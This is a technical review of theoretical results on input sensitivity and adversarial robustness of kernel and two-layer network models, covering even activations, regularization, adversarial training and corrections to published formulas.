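The label vector has length of order √n. The smallest eigenvalue of K is of order kd, so ‖K⁻¹‖ is of order 1/(kd). This eigenvalue scaling is plausible because each feature vector has squared length of order kd, and in high dimension the vectors point in different enough directions.

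The bound on G depends on the symmetry. Apart from a factor of 2 for the duplicated hidden layer, the kernel is

K(z, xᵢ) = (z·xᵢ) · (σ′(Wz)·σ′(Wxᵢ)).

By the product rule, one part of its gradient is xᵢ times the second dot product, which is a sum over the k neurons of σ′(wⱼ·z)σ′(wⱼ·xᵢ). In high dimension z and xᵢ are nearly orthogonal, so wⱼ·z and wⱼ·xᵢ behave like independent standard Gaussian variables. Because σ is even, σ′ is odd and averages to zero over a Gaussian. Positive and negative terms therefore largely cancel, and the sum is of order √k, up to a logarithm, instead of k. In this sense, the symmetry centres the kernel. The other part of the gradient contains the factor z·xᵢ, which is only about √d, compared with d for two identical inputs.

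Together these estimates give ‖G‖ of order at most log k·√d·(√k + √n). Multiplying the three factors by ‖z‖ = √d gives the theorem.

If σ′ had a nonzero average, the sum over neurons would be of order k. For n ≤ d and k of order d, the same calculation would give an upper bound of order √n, up to logarithms, instead of √(n/k). Dohmatob's infinite-width lower bound for kernels with a linear part is also of order √n.

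The estimate for K⁻¹ relies on the inputs being high-dimensional. Hou and colleagues study inputs drawn from a density on a cube of fixed dimension, where the two closest of the n inputs get closer as n grows. They show that the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK matrix is at most on the order of the distance between those two inputs, so ‖K⁻¹‖ grows without bound.

### In what sense this settles the 2020 conjecture

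The second half of the conjecture by Bubeck and colleagues is that some networks attain a Lipschitz constant of order √(n/k). Bombari and colleagues conclude that their theorem confirms this, although with a slightly different notion of sensitivity. The theorem is about the tangent-kernel model, but gradient descent on the actual network finds nearly the same function if the initialization is suitably rescaled.

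The result proves only part of the conjecture. The upper bound reaches √(n/k) only when k is at least of order n. This is the top of the conjectured range, where a sum of n localized ReLU neurons was already known to have a bounded Lipschitz constant. For smaller k, the theorem gives n/k up to a logarithmic factor, the same order as the earlier construction that assigned a group of inputs to each neuron. The bound also holds with high probability at a random test input, so it doesn't limit how steep the function can be at its worst point.

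The theorem shows that ordinary training finds a robust solution, so there is no need to construct one by hand. ReLU networks can also be robust interpolators, as the localized construction shows, but lazy training of a very wide ReLU network with zero initial output leads to a different interpolator, whose sensitivity is at least of order √n when n is below d.

### Experiments, and what the symmetry does

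Bombari and colleagues trained tangent-kernel models on Gaussian inputs with d = 1,000 and 400, 800 or 1,600 samples, averaging over 10 trials. With the square activation, sensitivity kept falling as they added neurons. With tanh, it levelled off at a value about ten times higher. One would expect this plateau from the √n bound, since tanh gives the kernel a linear part that adding neurons does not remove.

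They repeated the comparison on two classes each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, and made the weaker claim that the difference is "still visible". They also compared the cosine, which is an even function, with the softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU that is not even, and the results again supported the theory.

From these results they conjecture that the symmetry may be fundamental to robustness, but their proof suggests a weaker condition may be enough. The step that uses evenness needs only that σ′ averages to zero over a standard Gaussian. Some activations that aren't even also satisfy this, such as tanh(t) − ct, with c equal to the average slope of tanh, about 0.61. This function is odd, but its infinite-width tangent kernel has no linear part and starts at the third power of x·x′. The √n theorem doesn't cover this function, and the centring argument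 appears to still work. The published experiments can't show which property matters, because the activations tested have either both (the square and the cosine) or neither (tanh and the softplus).

### A worked example with the square activation

A network with the square activation shows how a model can fit noise with a small gradient. At infinite width, its tangent kernel is proportional to (x·x′)². In this example, the n = 500 inputs are unit vectors with random directions in d = 1,000 dimensions, and the labels are random signs.

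Two different inputs have a kernel value of only about 1/d = 0.001, compared with 1 for an input and itself. The weights that fit the data are therefore close to the labels, and

f(x) ≈ Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ·x)².

At a training input, nearly all of the label comes from that input's own term. At a new input, every dot product is about 1/√d, so the squares are tiny and f(x) is typically about 0.04 in size. The gradient is 2Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ·x)xᵢ, and its length is about 2√(n/d), or 1.4. Linear regression on the same data has a sensitivity of about 32 because its gradient, Σᵢ cᵢxᵢ with fitted weights cᵢ, lacks the small factors xᵢ·x.

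The quadratic model is also stable in the worst case. It has the form xᵀBx, where B is the sum of the matrices xᵢxᵢᵀ, each multiplied by its fitted weight. The largest singular value of B is at most a little over 3 here, so the Lipschitz constant on the sphere is below 7.

However, its predictions are also small. The distance to the point where f changes sign, roughly |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖, is a little under 3 per cent of the input's length, about the same as for linear regression. An adversary can therefore flip the sign of either model's prediction about equally easily.

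#### Widths above d

Bombari and colleagues leave the case of k much larger than d to future work, but the square activation gives a partial answer. A model with this activation computes a quadratic form with at most d(d + 1)/2 free coefficients, however many neurons it has. Replacing p with this number in the universal law gives a lower bound of order √(n/d) on the Lipschitz constant, the same order that the calculation above gives for the typical gradient.

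Adding neurons beyond about d therefore stops reducing the sensitivity, even though √(nd/p) keeps falling towards zero. If n = 100,000 and d = 1,000, the sensitivity is about 20 even at infinite width. For inputs uniform on the sphere, the same limit should apply to other even activations whose infinite-width kernel starts with a multiple of (x·x′)². The rule that a tangent-kernel model with an even activation is robust once p exceeds nd holds for widths up to order d, but not for all widths.

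### What the robust model learns

If the activation σ is even, its derivative σ′ is odd, so replacing x with −x flips the sign of both factors in the feature vector Φ(x) = x ⊗ σ′(Wx). The signs cancel, so the model gives the same output at x and −x and cannot represent a nonzero linear function. If the inputs are distributed symmetrically around zero, its squared error on a linear target is at least the target's variance, which is the error of predicting zero everywhere.

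The quadratic and higher even components remain, but learning them takes many samples. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, study inputs uniform on a sphere and kernels, including infinite-width tangent kernels, that do not change when both inputs are rotated together. If n is at most d^(ℓ+1−δ) for some fixed δ > 0, then for large d no weighted sum of the kernel functions K(xᵢ, x) can do better than the best polynomial of degree ℓ. With ℓ = 1, a kernel method can learn at most a linear function until n is nearly d².

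An even kernel cannot learn the linear part either. Together, the two facts imply that a tangent-kernel model with an even activation learns at most a constant when n is below about d². Neither Ghorbani and colleagues nor Bombari and colleagues state this inference.

The theorem on samples covers infinite width, but the robustness guarantee is for widths k up to order d, where the kernel depends on the particular random weights. A dimension count gives the same conclusion at these widths. The trained function lies in the span of the n functions K(xᵢ, x), which depends on the inputs and hidden weights but not on the labels. The quadratic functions on the sphere, excluding constants, form a space of about d²/2 dimensions. The inputs and hidden weights favour no direction, so on average the span captures at most about 2n/d² of the variance of any even target, or 0.1 per cent for n = 500 and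 d = 1,000.

Ghorbani and colleagues show that kernel ridge regression can learn quadratic targets once n is somewhat above d², provided the kernel has a quadratic component. Bounded sensitivity is guaranteed only up to about n = d. On uniformly distributed inputs, the guarantee therefore does not cover the sample sizes at which these models start to learn.

How much this weakens the robustness result depends on the labels. If they are pure noise, as in the 2020 conjecture, the best prediction at a new input is zero, and the model's prediction is close to that. The model therefore interpolates without harm, which disproves the idea that fitting noise always makes a tangent-kernel model sensitive. If the labels contain a strong signal, the even activation is an obstacle to learning it, but no model with bounded sensitivity could learn it anyway.

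An even model cannot learn a weak linear signal, such as w₀·x with ‖w₀‖ ≤ 1. This signal has a gradient of at most 1, so a robust model could represent it. A tangent kernel with a linear part can learn it, but the minimum-norm interpolator also uses that part to fit noise. At infinite width with n below d, this gives the interpolator a gradient of order √n.

The inference may not carry over to images. The negative of a centred image is rarely a plausible image, so having to treat the two alike may do little harm to a model's predictions. Images also vary in far fewer effective dimensions than they have pixels. An even model might therefore learn a good deal from MNIST or CIFAR-10 while staying less sensitive than a tanh model. Bombari and colleagues plot sensitivity but not test error, so their plots don't show how much of the difference on these datasets comes from weaker predictions.

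## Can regularization or adversarial training reduce the sensitivity?

Regularization reduces the sensitivity, but only by leaving label noise unfitted. Keeping the sensitivity bounded can require giving up nearly all of the fit. Adversarial training fits the model to perturbed inputs, which directly penalizes large gradients. In random-features models trained this way, adding neurons can increase the error on adversarial inputs.

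### How much noise has to stay unfitted

Dohmatob's lower bounds on the Sobolev seminorm all contain the factor ε* − ε, the lowest attainable test error minus the model's training error. This factor shrinks as the training error rises. When the training error reaches the noise level, the bounds are zero and no longer rule out any value of the seminorm. The bounds also cover ridge regression, which keeps the weights small by adding a penalty λ‖θ‖² to the squared training error.

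Linear regression on pure noise illustrates this trade-off. In very high dimension the n inputs are almost orthogonal, and the ridge penalty multiplies the minimum-norm solution by c = 1/(1 + λ). The gradient then has length cζ√n, and the training error is (1 − c)²ζ². With n = 500 and ζ = 1, the unpenalized gradient has length 22. Halving it raises the training error from zero to a quarter of the noise variance. Reducing it to 1 requires c ≈ 0.045, which raises the training error to 91 per cent of the noise variance. Here ε* − ε is 2c − c², so the bound (ε* − ε)√n stays within a factor of two of the gradient's length for every λ.

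A penalty that stays fixed while the dataset grows does not keep the sensitivity bounded. Dohmatob proves that for random-features models with n, d and k growing in proportion, the seminorm remains of order √n under any fixed ridge penalty. In the linear example, λ would have to grow like √n to keep the gradient bounded.

### Peaks in the sensitivity

Dohmatob tested ridge penalties of 0, 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³ on labels equal to w₀·x plus noise. The tangent-kernel models were the ones described earlier, with d = 50 and k = 40, and the random-features models he plotted had d = 300 and k = 600. The activations were ReLU, tanh, the absolute value and erf, an S-shaped function similar to tanh. For each setting, he drew 10 datasets, combined each with 15 sets of random hidden weights, and estimated the seminorm from 500 random points.

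Without a penalty, the seminorm peaked sharply at particular sample sizes and fell after each peak, a pattern called multiple descent.

| Model | Peak at | Activations, as Dohmatob describes them | Explained by his theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tangent kernel | n = kd | all four | no |
| Tangent kernel | n = k | tanh and erf | no |
| Random features | n = d | all four | no |
| Random features | n = k | tanh and erf | yes |

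The test error peaked at the same sample sizes. More label noise made the peaks higher, while ridge regression lowered the seminorm and removed them.

The random-features peak at n = k comes from the output weights. The feature matrix is square there, so only one weight vector fits the labels exactly. The matrix also has singular values close to zero, and fitting noise in the corresponding directions takes very large weights. With more neurons, many weight vectors fit the labels exactly, including much shorter ones. Dohmatob shows that the seminorm is proportional to the length of the output weight vector, up to constants, so the seminorm diverges when that length does. Any fixed positive ridge penalty prevents this divergence.

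His theorem implies this divergence for all four activations, but when he describes the plots, he mentions it only for tanh and erf. He probably swapped the two random-features peaks. *Triple descent and the Two Kinds of Overfitting* (d'Ascoli, Sagun and Biroli, 2020) studies the ordinary test error of random-features models and reports the reverse of his description, with a peak at n = k for every nonlinear activation and a peak at n = d only for activations close to linear.

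### Why there are two kinds of peak

d'Ascoli and colleagues split each feature into a part linear in the input and a remainder that behaves like random noise. The linear part accounts for none of the mean square of the absolute value, half of the ReLU's and about 92 per cent of tanh's. Because inputs have d dimensions, the linear parts of all k features together have rank at most d. They are worst conditioned at n = d, as in ordinary linear regression. The nonlinear remainder fills in the missing directions and prevents a true divergence there, leaving only a soft peak.

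The peak in test error at n = d comes entirely from label noise. The peak at n = k also comes from the random hidden weights, so it remains even when the labels are noiseless.

This account extends to sensitivity. The gradient of a random-features model is Σⱼ vⱼσ′(wⱼ·x)wⱼ, and its average over inputs is roughly a constant times Σⱼ vⱼwⱼ. d'Ascoli and colleagues show that the length of Σⱼ vⱼwⱼ peaks at n = d when the noise is strong. The seminorm is at least as large as the length of the average gradient, so a high enough peak in that length forces a peak in the seminorm.

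The same reasoning suggests that the first tangent-kernel peak is at n = d = 50 instead of n = k = 40, because the linear part of the tangent-kernel features has rank d. Dohmatob's sample sizes were 100 apart, so the experiments can't distinguish the two locations.

The studies also differ on the effect of ridge regression. d'Ascoli and colleagues found that it flattens the peak at n = k but barely affects the one at n = d, which the nonlinearity already regularizes. Dohmatob found that it removes both peaks. The scale of his inputs may explain the difference. With inputs and hidden weights of length 1 and d = 300, the dot products are only about 0.06, where tanh is almost exactly linear. The nonlinear part then regularizes little, so an explicit penalty can have more effect.

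### Early stopping and gradient penalties

Stopping gradient descent early also leaves noise unfitted. In the example with almost orthogonal inputs, gradient descent from zero fits every label at the same rate, so stopping early gives the same solutions as ridge regression. In general, the time needed to fit a direction is inversely proportional to its eigenvalue. The peak at n = k comes from tiny eigenvalues, so it forms late. d'Ascoli and colleagues observed this late formation in trained three-layer networks, where the peak at n = d appeared early and persisted. Early stopping should help much more against the divergence at n = k than against the softer peak at n = d.

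Regularization can help even when the data contain no noise. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (2021) proves that, for linear models with Gaussian inputs, a positive ridge penalty lowers the error under adversarial attack on noiseless data. Early stopping had a similar effect in its experiments. Dohmatob's bounds assume label noise, so they do not explain this benefit.

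One can also penalize the input gradient. According to *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026), increasing this penalty in kernel ridge regression strictly increases the training error. For a linear kernel, the penalty is equivalent to a larger ridge penalty, since the gradient is the weight vector. For kernels that depend only on the difference between two inputs, it suppresses a component of frequency ω by an amount that grows with ‖ω‖², so it removes rapid variation first, whereas ridge regression applies the same penalty at every frequency.

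### Attacks of a fixed size

Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, study the error, rather than the gradient, when an adversary can move an input by up to r. They consider the lowest adversarial risk that any method can guarantee if it must fit every training label to within δ. They assume that the true function is smooth on a cube of fixed dimension d and that the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation ζ.

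The requirement to fit the labels adds a term to the best attainable risk. This term depends on how far the largest noise value within the adversary's reach exceeds δ:

- If δ is at least a large enough multiple of √(log n), the extra term is negligible. But the largest of n noise values is only about ζ√(2 log n), or 4.3ζ for n = 10,000. A method can therefore meet this requirement without fitting any noise at all.
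- If δ stays below a fixed multiple of ζ, the risk does not go to zero once r is of order n^(−1/d), the typical distance between neighbouring training inputs. For slightly larger r it grows like log(nrᵈ), and eventually exceeds the risk of predicting zero everywhere.

In the second case, more data therefore makes the guarantee worse. Letting δ grow more slowly than √(log n) helps little, because the risk then falls more slowly than any power of n when r is of order n^(−1/d) or more.

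Fitting noisy labels more closely can make a model more sensitive to attacks without raising its ordinary error. Peng and Yang showed this in a simulation with 80 samples, one input dimension and noise of standard deviation about 0.7. They started from a standard smoothing method and changed its output only at the training inputs, to bring it within δ of each label. The ordinary error was 0.072 with or without the change. Under attacks of size 0.05, the error rose to 0.158 for the original method, 0.203 for δ ≈ 0.9 and 0.489 for δ = 0.3. A minimum-norm ReLU network that fitted every label had an ordinary error of 0.82, which rose to 2.64 under the same attacks.

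The result applies to every method, including tangent-kernel models with even activations, but only when the dimension d is fixed. As d grows, n^(−1/d) approaches 1, and a small perturbation can no longer reach a training input. The result therefore does not conflict with the robust tangent-kernel interpolators, whose robustness is guaranteed for n at most of order d.

### Adversarial training of random-features models

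Adversarial training minimizes the average squared error after an adversary has moved each training input by up to r to make the error as large as possible. Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, calculate exactly how the resulting error depends on width for a random-features model. Their inputs are standard Gaussian, and the labels are β·x plus noise of variance ζ², with ‖β‖ = 1. The activation is the ReLU minus a constant that gives each feature mean zero. They let n, d and k grow in proportion.

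#### How they obtain the exact error

A small perturbation pushes few neurons across the ReLU's kink, so the model is nearly linear over the adversary's range. The largest error at an input x with label y is then approximately

|y − f(x)| + r‖∇f(x)‖.

Adversarial training minimizes the average square of this quantity, so it trades fit against gradient length. In high dimension the gradient has nearly the same length s at almost every input. The error under attack on new data therefore becomes

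M² + 2√(2/π)·rMs + r²s²,

where M² is the ordinary test error, label noise included.

To find M and s for the trained model, Hassani and Javanmard first prove that replacing the nonlinear part of each feature with independent Gaussian noise leaves the limiting error unchanged. They then apply the convex Gaussian min-max theorem, which replaces an optimization problem containing a large Gaussian matrix with one containing only two Gaussian vectors. This reduces training to an optimization over five numbers. Simulations with d = 100 and n = 300 closely matched the predictions.

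#### When more width hurts

Without an adversary, the test error peaks at width k = n and then falls, reaching its lowest value at infinite width. Hassani and Javanmard find that even weak attacks can make the best width finite. With n = 3d and noiseless labels, this happens for attacks up to r = 0.5. The best width is then somewhat above n, and the error under attack rises with every neuron added beyond it. With noise variance 0.5, the same happens for r up to 0.05.

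More data per dimension can strengthen the effect. At r = 0.1, which is 1 per cent of a typical input's length when d = 100, some of the curves for n/d = 100 and 1,000 rise over the whole range of widths. In another setting, with n/d of at least 10, the best model has fewer neurons than samples. In the formula, M can fall while s grows, so greater width can reduce ordinary error and still do harm.

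For strong attacks, with r of 1 or more, the trained model does worse than predicting zero at every width, partly because the target function is also sensitive to input changes. At r = 1 and noise variance 0.5, the formula gives an error of 2.6 for the true function β·x and 1.5 for predicting zero. But training could have set all the weights to zero, so a model that does worse than zero on new data has overfitted its adversarial training set. The weak-attack results are better evidence about the effect of width, because the true function still predicts well under weak attacks.

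This is consistent with the universal law of robustness, which requires many parameters only of models that fit the training data to below the noise level. Adversarially trained models don't have to fit that closely, and Hassani and Javanmard point out that a smaller model can fit the training data less closely and have a smaller Lipschitz constant. Their analysis includes a ridge penalty only in the limit where it goes to zero, so it doesn't settle whether a well-chosen penalty would make large widths harmless. Such a penalty might, since ridge regression helps in linear models.

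#### Training time and other kernels

The benefit of adversarial training also depends on how long it runs. Fu and Wang (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs*, prove that a linearized network can closely approximate an adversarially trained wide network. For squared error, they find that very long adversarial training produces the same network as ordinary training, which removes the benefit. This gives a theoretical reason to stop early. They also derive a training algorithm for infinitely wide networks, which were about as robust as finite ones in experiments.

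Perturbing the inputs during training is harder for kernel models in general. Yadav and colleagues call it an open problem because the best solution may no longer be a weighted sum of the n kernel functions K(xᵢ, x). For small perturbations, they propose a linear approximation that makes the binary classification problem convex. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (2025) perturbs the features instead of the inputs, which reduces training to repeated kernel ridge regression with a penalty that adapts to the noise level. Yadav and colleagues argue that earlier feature-space methods are often too conservative because they protect against feature changes that no small input change could produce.

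## How do lazy, intermediate and fully trained networks compare when data are unlimited?

When trained on unlimited data, a two-layer network with the square activation is about as steep as the part of the target function it has learned. A fully trained network is usually steeper than a lazy one of the same width because it learns more of the target. Dohmatob and Bietti, who made this comparison, also concluded that random initialization makes lazy networks less robust. Their theorem cannot be right for unlimited data, because training then removes the influence of the initialization, but initialization does reduce robustness when data are limited.

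### The setting and the three models

The inputs are standard Gaussian vectors, and the target is g(x) = xᵀBx − tr(B), where B is a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues. Subtracting tr(B), the sum of B's diagonal entries, makes the target's mean zero. The network width k and the input dimension d both grow while their ratio ρ = k/d stays fixed.

With unlimited data, training minimizes the expected squared error over the whole input distribution. If the labels contained independent noise of variance ζ², this error would be E(f − g)² + ζ², and the same model would minimize it. Since no model fits noise in this setting, the lower bounds that rely on fitting noise do not apply, and any lack of robustness must have another cause.

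Dohmatob and Bietti describe each trained model f by two numbers. The test error is E(f − g)² divided by E g², where g is the target, and the gradient energy is S(f)² divided by S(g)². A model that predicts zero everywhere has a test error of 1 and an energy of 0, while the target has a test error of 0 and an energy of 1.

They compare three models with the square activation:

- The fully trained network computes Σⱼ(wⱼ·x)² plus a constant. Stochastic gradient descent adjusts the hidden weights and the constant, with a new sample at every step, while the output weights stay at 1.
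- The random-features model computes Σⱼ vⱼ((wⱼ·x)² − 1), and training adjusts only the output weights vⱼ.
- The tangent-kernel model computes 2Σⱼ(aⱼ·x)(wⱼ·x) plus a constant, and training adjusts the vectors aⱼ. This version leaves out the network's initial output.

Unless stated otherwise, the hidden weights wⱼ in the last two models are random Gaussian vectors with no preferred direction and length about 1. All three models compute a quadratic form xᵀMx plus a constant, but they differ in which matrices M they can produce.

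### How much of the target each model learns

*Limitations of Lazy Training of Two-layers Neural Networks* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2019) gives the test errors. They depend on the eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … of B and on β = tr(B)²/(d‖B‖²_F), which measures how close the eigenvalues are to being equal. β is 1 when B is a multiple of the identity and 1/d when B has rank one.

| Model | Test error relative to predicting zero |
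|---|---|
| Fully trained | 1 − (λ₁² + … + λₖ²)/‖B‖²_F for k < d, and 0 for k ≥ d |
| Tangent kernel | (1 − ρ)² + βρ(1 − ρ) for ρ < 1, and 0 for ρ ≥ 1 |
| Random features | 1 − βρ/(1 + ρ) |

The fully trained network can represent any quadratic form that has rank at most k and no negative eigenvalues. The best such approximation to B keeps B's k largest eigenvalues and drops the rest. Ghorbani and colleagues prove that gradient descent with very small steps finds this approximation from almost any random start, so the final function does not depend on the initialization. Gradient descent does not get stuck because every local minimum of the expected error is a global minimum, and at every other stationary point the error curves downwards in some direction.

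In the tangent-kernel model, the hidden weights span a random subspace of k dimensions. B splits into a block inside this subspace, a block outside it, and two blocks that link the inside to the outside. By choosing the aⱼ, the model can match the inside and linking blocks exactly, but its outside block is always zero. The test error is therefore the share of ‖B‖²_F in the outside block. If B = uuᵀ for a unit vector u, about 1 − ρ of u's squared length lies outside the subspace, so the test error is about (1 − ρ)². Once k reaches d, the subspace is the whole space and the test error is zero.

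Random features learn much less. Each feature (wⱼ·x)² − 1 contains a part proportional to ‖x‖² − d, which all neurons share and which has a variance of about 2/d. The rest has a variance of about 2, depends on the direction of wⱼ, and is nearly uncorrelated between neurons. Averaging the k features preserves the shared part and reduces the variance of the rest to about 2/k. The shared part then makes up a fraction (2/d)/(2/d + 2/k) = ρ/(1 + ρ) of the average's variance, and the model can learn the same fraction of the target ‖x‖² − d. It learns almost nothing else about B, because a quadratic form has about d²/2 free coefficients and the model adjusts only k numbers.

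Random features whose weights favour no direction mostly learn the input's norm. The target depends only on this norm if B is a multiple of the identity, but the norm carries almost no information about the target if B has rank one.

Ghorbani and colleagues tested the formulas in simulations with d = 450 and widths from 45 to 4,500. Their B was diagonal, with entries drawn from an exponential distribution, for which β is about 0.5. The test errors closely matched the predictions. They also found the same ordering of the three models for a classification problem with two Gaussian classes. For that problem, they calculated only the lowest error a network could reach and did not prove that gradient descent reaches it.

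### Why test error and energy sum to one

For each of these models, the test error and the energy sum to 1. Dohmatob and Bietti present this as a new trade-off between accuracy and robustness and derive it separately for each model, but a single geometric argument covers all three.

Like the target, every function of the form xᵀMx − tr(M) has a mean squared gradient of 4‖M‖²_F, which is twice its variance. The energy of a trained model is therefore its variance divided by the target's variance.

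Training picks the function f in the model's class that is closest to g. Each class contains every positive multiple of its members, apart from the constant, which keeps the mean at zero. At the closest f, the error g − f must therefore be uncorrelated with f, since otherwise scaling f slightly up or down would bring it closer to g. Pythagoras' theorem then gives

E g² = E f² + E(g − f)².

Dividing by E g² turns the first term on the right into the energy and the second into the test error.

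The table shows both numbers, test error first, for networks with half as many neurons as input dimensions (ρ = 0.5). The middle row uses the exponential eigenvalues from Ghorbani and colleagues' experiments.

| Target matrix B | Fully trained | Tangent kernel | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple of the identity | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.67, 0.33 |
| Exponential eigenvalues | 0.03, 0.97 | 0.375, 0.625 | 0.83, 0.17 |
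| Rank one | 0, 1 | 0.25, 0.75 | 1, 0 |

If B is a multiple of the identity, no direction matters more than another, so choosing directions during training is no better than picking them at random. If B has unequal eigenvalues, the fully trained network finds the important directions, unlike the tangent-kernel model.

A low energy can mean that a model has learned very little. Random features have the lowest energy in every row, but on the rank-one target their energy is zero because they predict zero everywhere. The comparison therefore gives no reason to prefer lazy training for robustness. An energy of 1 isn't a sign of a defect, since the target itself has that energy.

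Random features can have lower test error if their weights suit the target. When the weights' covariance is proportional to B, test error on the target with exponential eigenvalues falls from 0.83 to 0.50 and the model's energy rises from 0.17 to 0.50. As the width ratio grows, the test error tends to 0 and the energy to 1. Dohmatob and Bietti describe this as the robustness gap between model and target closing as the two align.

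#### How far the trade-off goes

The sum of 1 is a property of the best fit within a class, and other models can have a smaller sum. Halving the output of a perfectly trained network gives a test error of 0.25 and an energy of 0.25. What does hold for every differentiable function is the weaker inequality

√(test error) + √(energy) ≥ 1.

For centred quadratic functions, this is the triangle inequality. Any other function of Gaussian inputs splits into uncorrelated polynomial parts of different degrees, and parts of a degree other than two can only increase the test error and the energy. So a model with a test error of 0.01 must have an energy of at least 0.81, and an accurate model cannot be much flatter than its target, however it was trained.

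Dohmatob and Bietti also state that test error and energy sum to 1 for random features with other activations, but their formulas do not give this in general. The degree-ℓ part of a function has a mean squared gradient of ℓ times its variance, so for the same variance, linear parts add less to the energy than quadratic ones, and cubic and higher parts add more. For the absolute value minus its mean, with ρ = 0.5 and B a multiple of the identity, the formulas give a test error of about 0.70 and an energy of about 0.38, which sum to 1.08. An activation with strong high-degree parts can push the energy above 1, so the claim that random features are always at least as stable as the target needs a restriction on the activation. As the width ratio grows without limit, the extra parts average out and the sum returns to 1.

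#### Perturbations that work on every input

The energy measures sensitivity to an adversary who tailors the perturbation to each input. Dohmatob and Bietti also consider a universal perturbation, a single shift applied to all inputs. Its effect depends on the largest eigenvalue of the average of ∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ, whereas S(f)² is the sum of all the eigenvalues. For f(x) = xᵀMx, this average is 4M².

Two targets with the same S(g) can therefore differ greatly in their sensitivity to a universal perturbation. If B has rank one, every gradient points along the same line, and a universal perturbation is as strong as a tailored one in root mean square. If B is a multiple of the identity, the gradient points in a different direction for each input, and a universal perturbation is weaker by a factor of √d, or about 21 for d = 450. A fully trained network with enough neurons reproduces the target, so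 it is equally sensitive. On the rank-one target with ρ = 0.5, the tangent-kernel model is about 81 per cent as sensitive to a universal perturbation as the target, even though it leaves a quarter of the target's variance unexplained.

### Errors in the printed formulas

Several of Dohmatob and Bietti's energy formulas contradict the projection argument or each other. The latest version of the paper, from July 2022, still contains them.

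#### Random features

The general theorem on random features gives an energy of βρ/(1 + ρ) for the square activation, which agrees with the projection argument. The corollary for this activation instead gives β(ρ/(ρ + 2))². When B is a multiple of the identity and ρ = 0.5, the theorem gives 0.33 and the corollary gives 0.04.

The proof of the corollary omits one of the two terms in the theorem's numerator, which lowers the result to 0.11. The printed statement also has 2/k where the proof gives 1/k, which accounts for the rest of the difference. All these expressions tend to β for very wide networks, so the corollary's limit is right. Dohmatob and Bietti report that their experiments match both the theorem and the corollary perfectly, but the two differ too much at moderate widths for both to be correct.

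#### The tangent kernel without initialization

For the tangent-kernel model with ρ ≤ 1, the paper gives an energy of

(ρ + ρ²)/2 + β(ρ − ρ²)/2.

The projection argument gives 1 minus the test error, which is 2ρ − ρ² − βρ(1 − ρ). The paper's formula agrees with this when β = 1, but for a rank-one target with ρ = 0.5 it gives 0.375 instead of 0.75.

The proof uses the wrong fitted matrix. If P is the projection onto the span of the hidden weights, the best fit to B is PB + BP − PBP, which contains the inside block and both linking blocks in full. The proof uses (PB + BP)/2, which contains only half of each linking block. When B is a multiple of the identity, the linking blocks are zero and the mistake has no effect. The experiments used only such a B, so the mistake could not show up in their results. The paper's conclusion that this model is at least as robust as the target still holds, because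 a projection never has more variance than the function it approximates.

#### The tangent kernel with initialization

The most important error concerns the intermediate regime, where the trained model is f₀ plus a correction. Here f₀(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ(wⱼ·x)² is the network's initial output, and the output weights vⱼ are random with mean zero and variance 1/k. According to the theorem, the initialization leaves the expected test error unchanged and raises the expected energy by the energy of f₀.

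These two statements contradict each other when k ≥ d. The test error is then zero, so the model equals the target and must have an energy of exactly 1. But f₀ has an energy of about 1/‖B‖²_F, which is 2 for a target with variance 1, so the theorem would give the model an energy of 3.

The proof in the paper mistakenly computes the energy of the correction alone, where f₀ still appears, instead of first adding the correction to f₀. Training fits the correction to g − f₀. The model can represent f₀ exactly, by setting aⱼ = vⱼwⱼ/2, so the best correction is the learned part of g, minus f₀. Adding this correction to f₀ cancels the initialization and leaves the learned part of g, the same function as before. In the unlimited-data setting, the first part of the theorem is therefore right and the second part is wrong.

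Dohmatob and Bietti report that, in experiments with a million samples and d = 450, a large initialization raised the energy as predicted but left the test error unchanged. A quadratic form in 450 dimensions has about 101,000 free coefficients, so a million noiseless samples determine it completely, and a fully fitted model with k ≥ d would have reproduced the target. The plotted energies are probably also those of the correction.

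The cancellation occurs in the linear model but need not occur in the network it approximates. Setting aⱼ = −vⱼwⱼ/2 corresponds to moving each hidden weight vector halfway to zero, and a network with halved hidden weights would still output a quarter of f₀. The linear model approximates the network accurately only at widths well above d, where much smaller movements can cancel f₀.

### When the initialization does matter

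Training on unlimited data removes the effect of the initialization because the value of f₀ is known at every input. With a finite dataset, it is known only at the training inputs, so the initialization can reduce both robustness and accuracy in the intermediate regime, even if the labels contain no noise.

#### The part that training never reaches

Suppose the initial function is itself linear in the features, f₀(x) = Φ(x)·θ₀. This is the case for random features, where θ₀ contains the initial output weights. It also holds for the tangent kernel of a ReLU or square network, because σ(t) is then a multiple of tσ′(t). The earlier formula for the gradient descent solution then becomes

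θ* = (I − Π)θ₀ + Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹Y,

where Π is the projection onto the span of the training feature vectors. The second term is the minimum-norm interpolator, and the first is the part of θ₀ that gradient descent cannot change. This part adds a function that is zero at every training input but not elsewhere.

If θ₀ has a random direction in p dimensions, about 1 − n/p of its squared length remains. When n reaches p and the features are linearly independent, none remains, which agrees with the unlimited-data result.

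In the earlier linear regression example, with n = 500, d = 1,000 and pure noise as labels, the weight vector fitted from zero has a length of about 32. An initial weight vector that produces outputs of size about 1 also has a length of about 32. Training removes half of its squared length, leaving a vector of length 22. This remainder is orthogonal to the fitted vector, so the final gradient has a length of about 39. If the labels were all zero, with no noise, the gradient would still have a length of 22.

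The effect can be much larger in Dohmatob and Bietti's setting. One example is a tangent-kernel model with the square activation, d = 450 and a width well above d, fitted to a target of rank one and variance 1. Training on 10,000 noiseless samples determines about 10 per cent of the 101,000 coefficients.

| Start of training | Test error | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Zero output | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Random output, output weights of variance 1/k | 2.7 | 1.9 |

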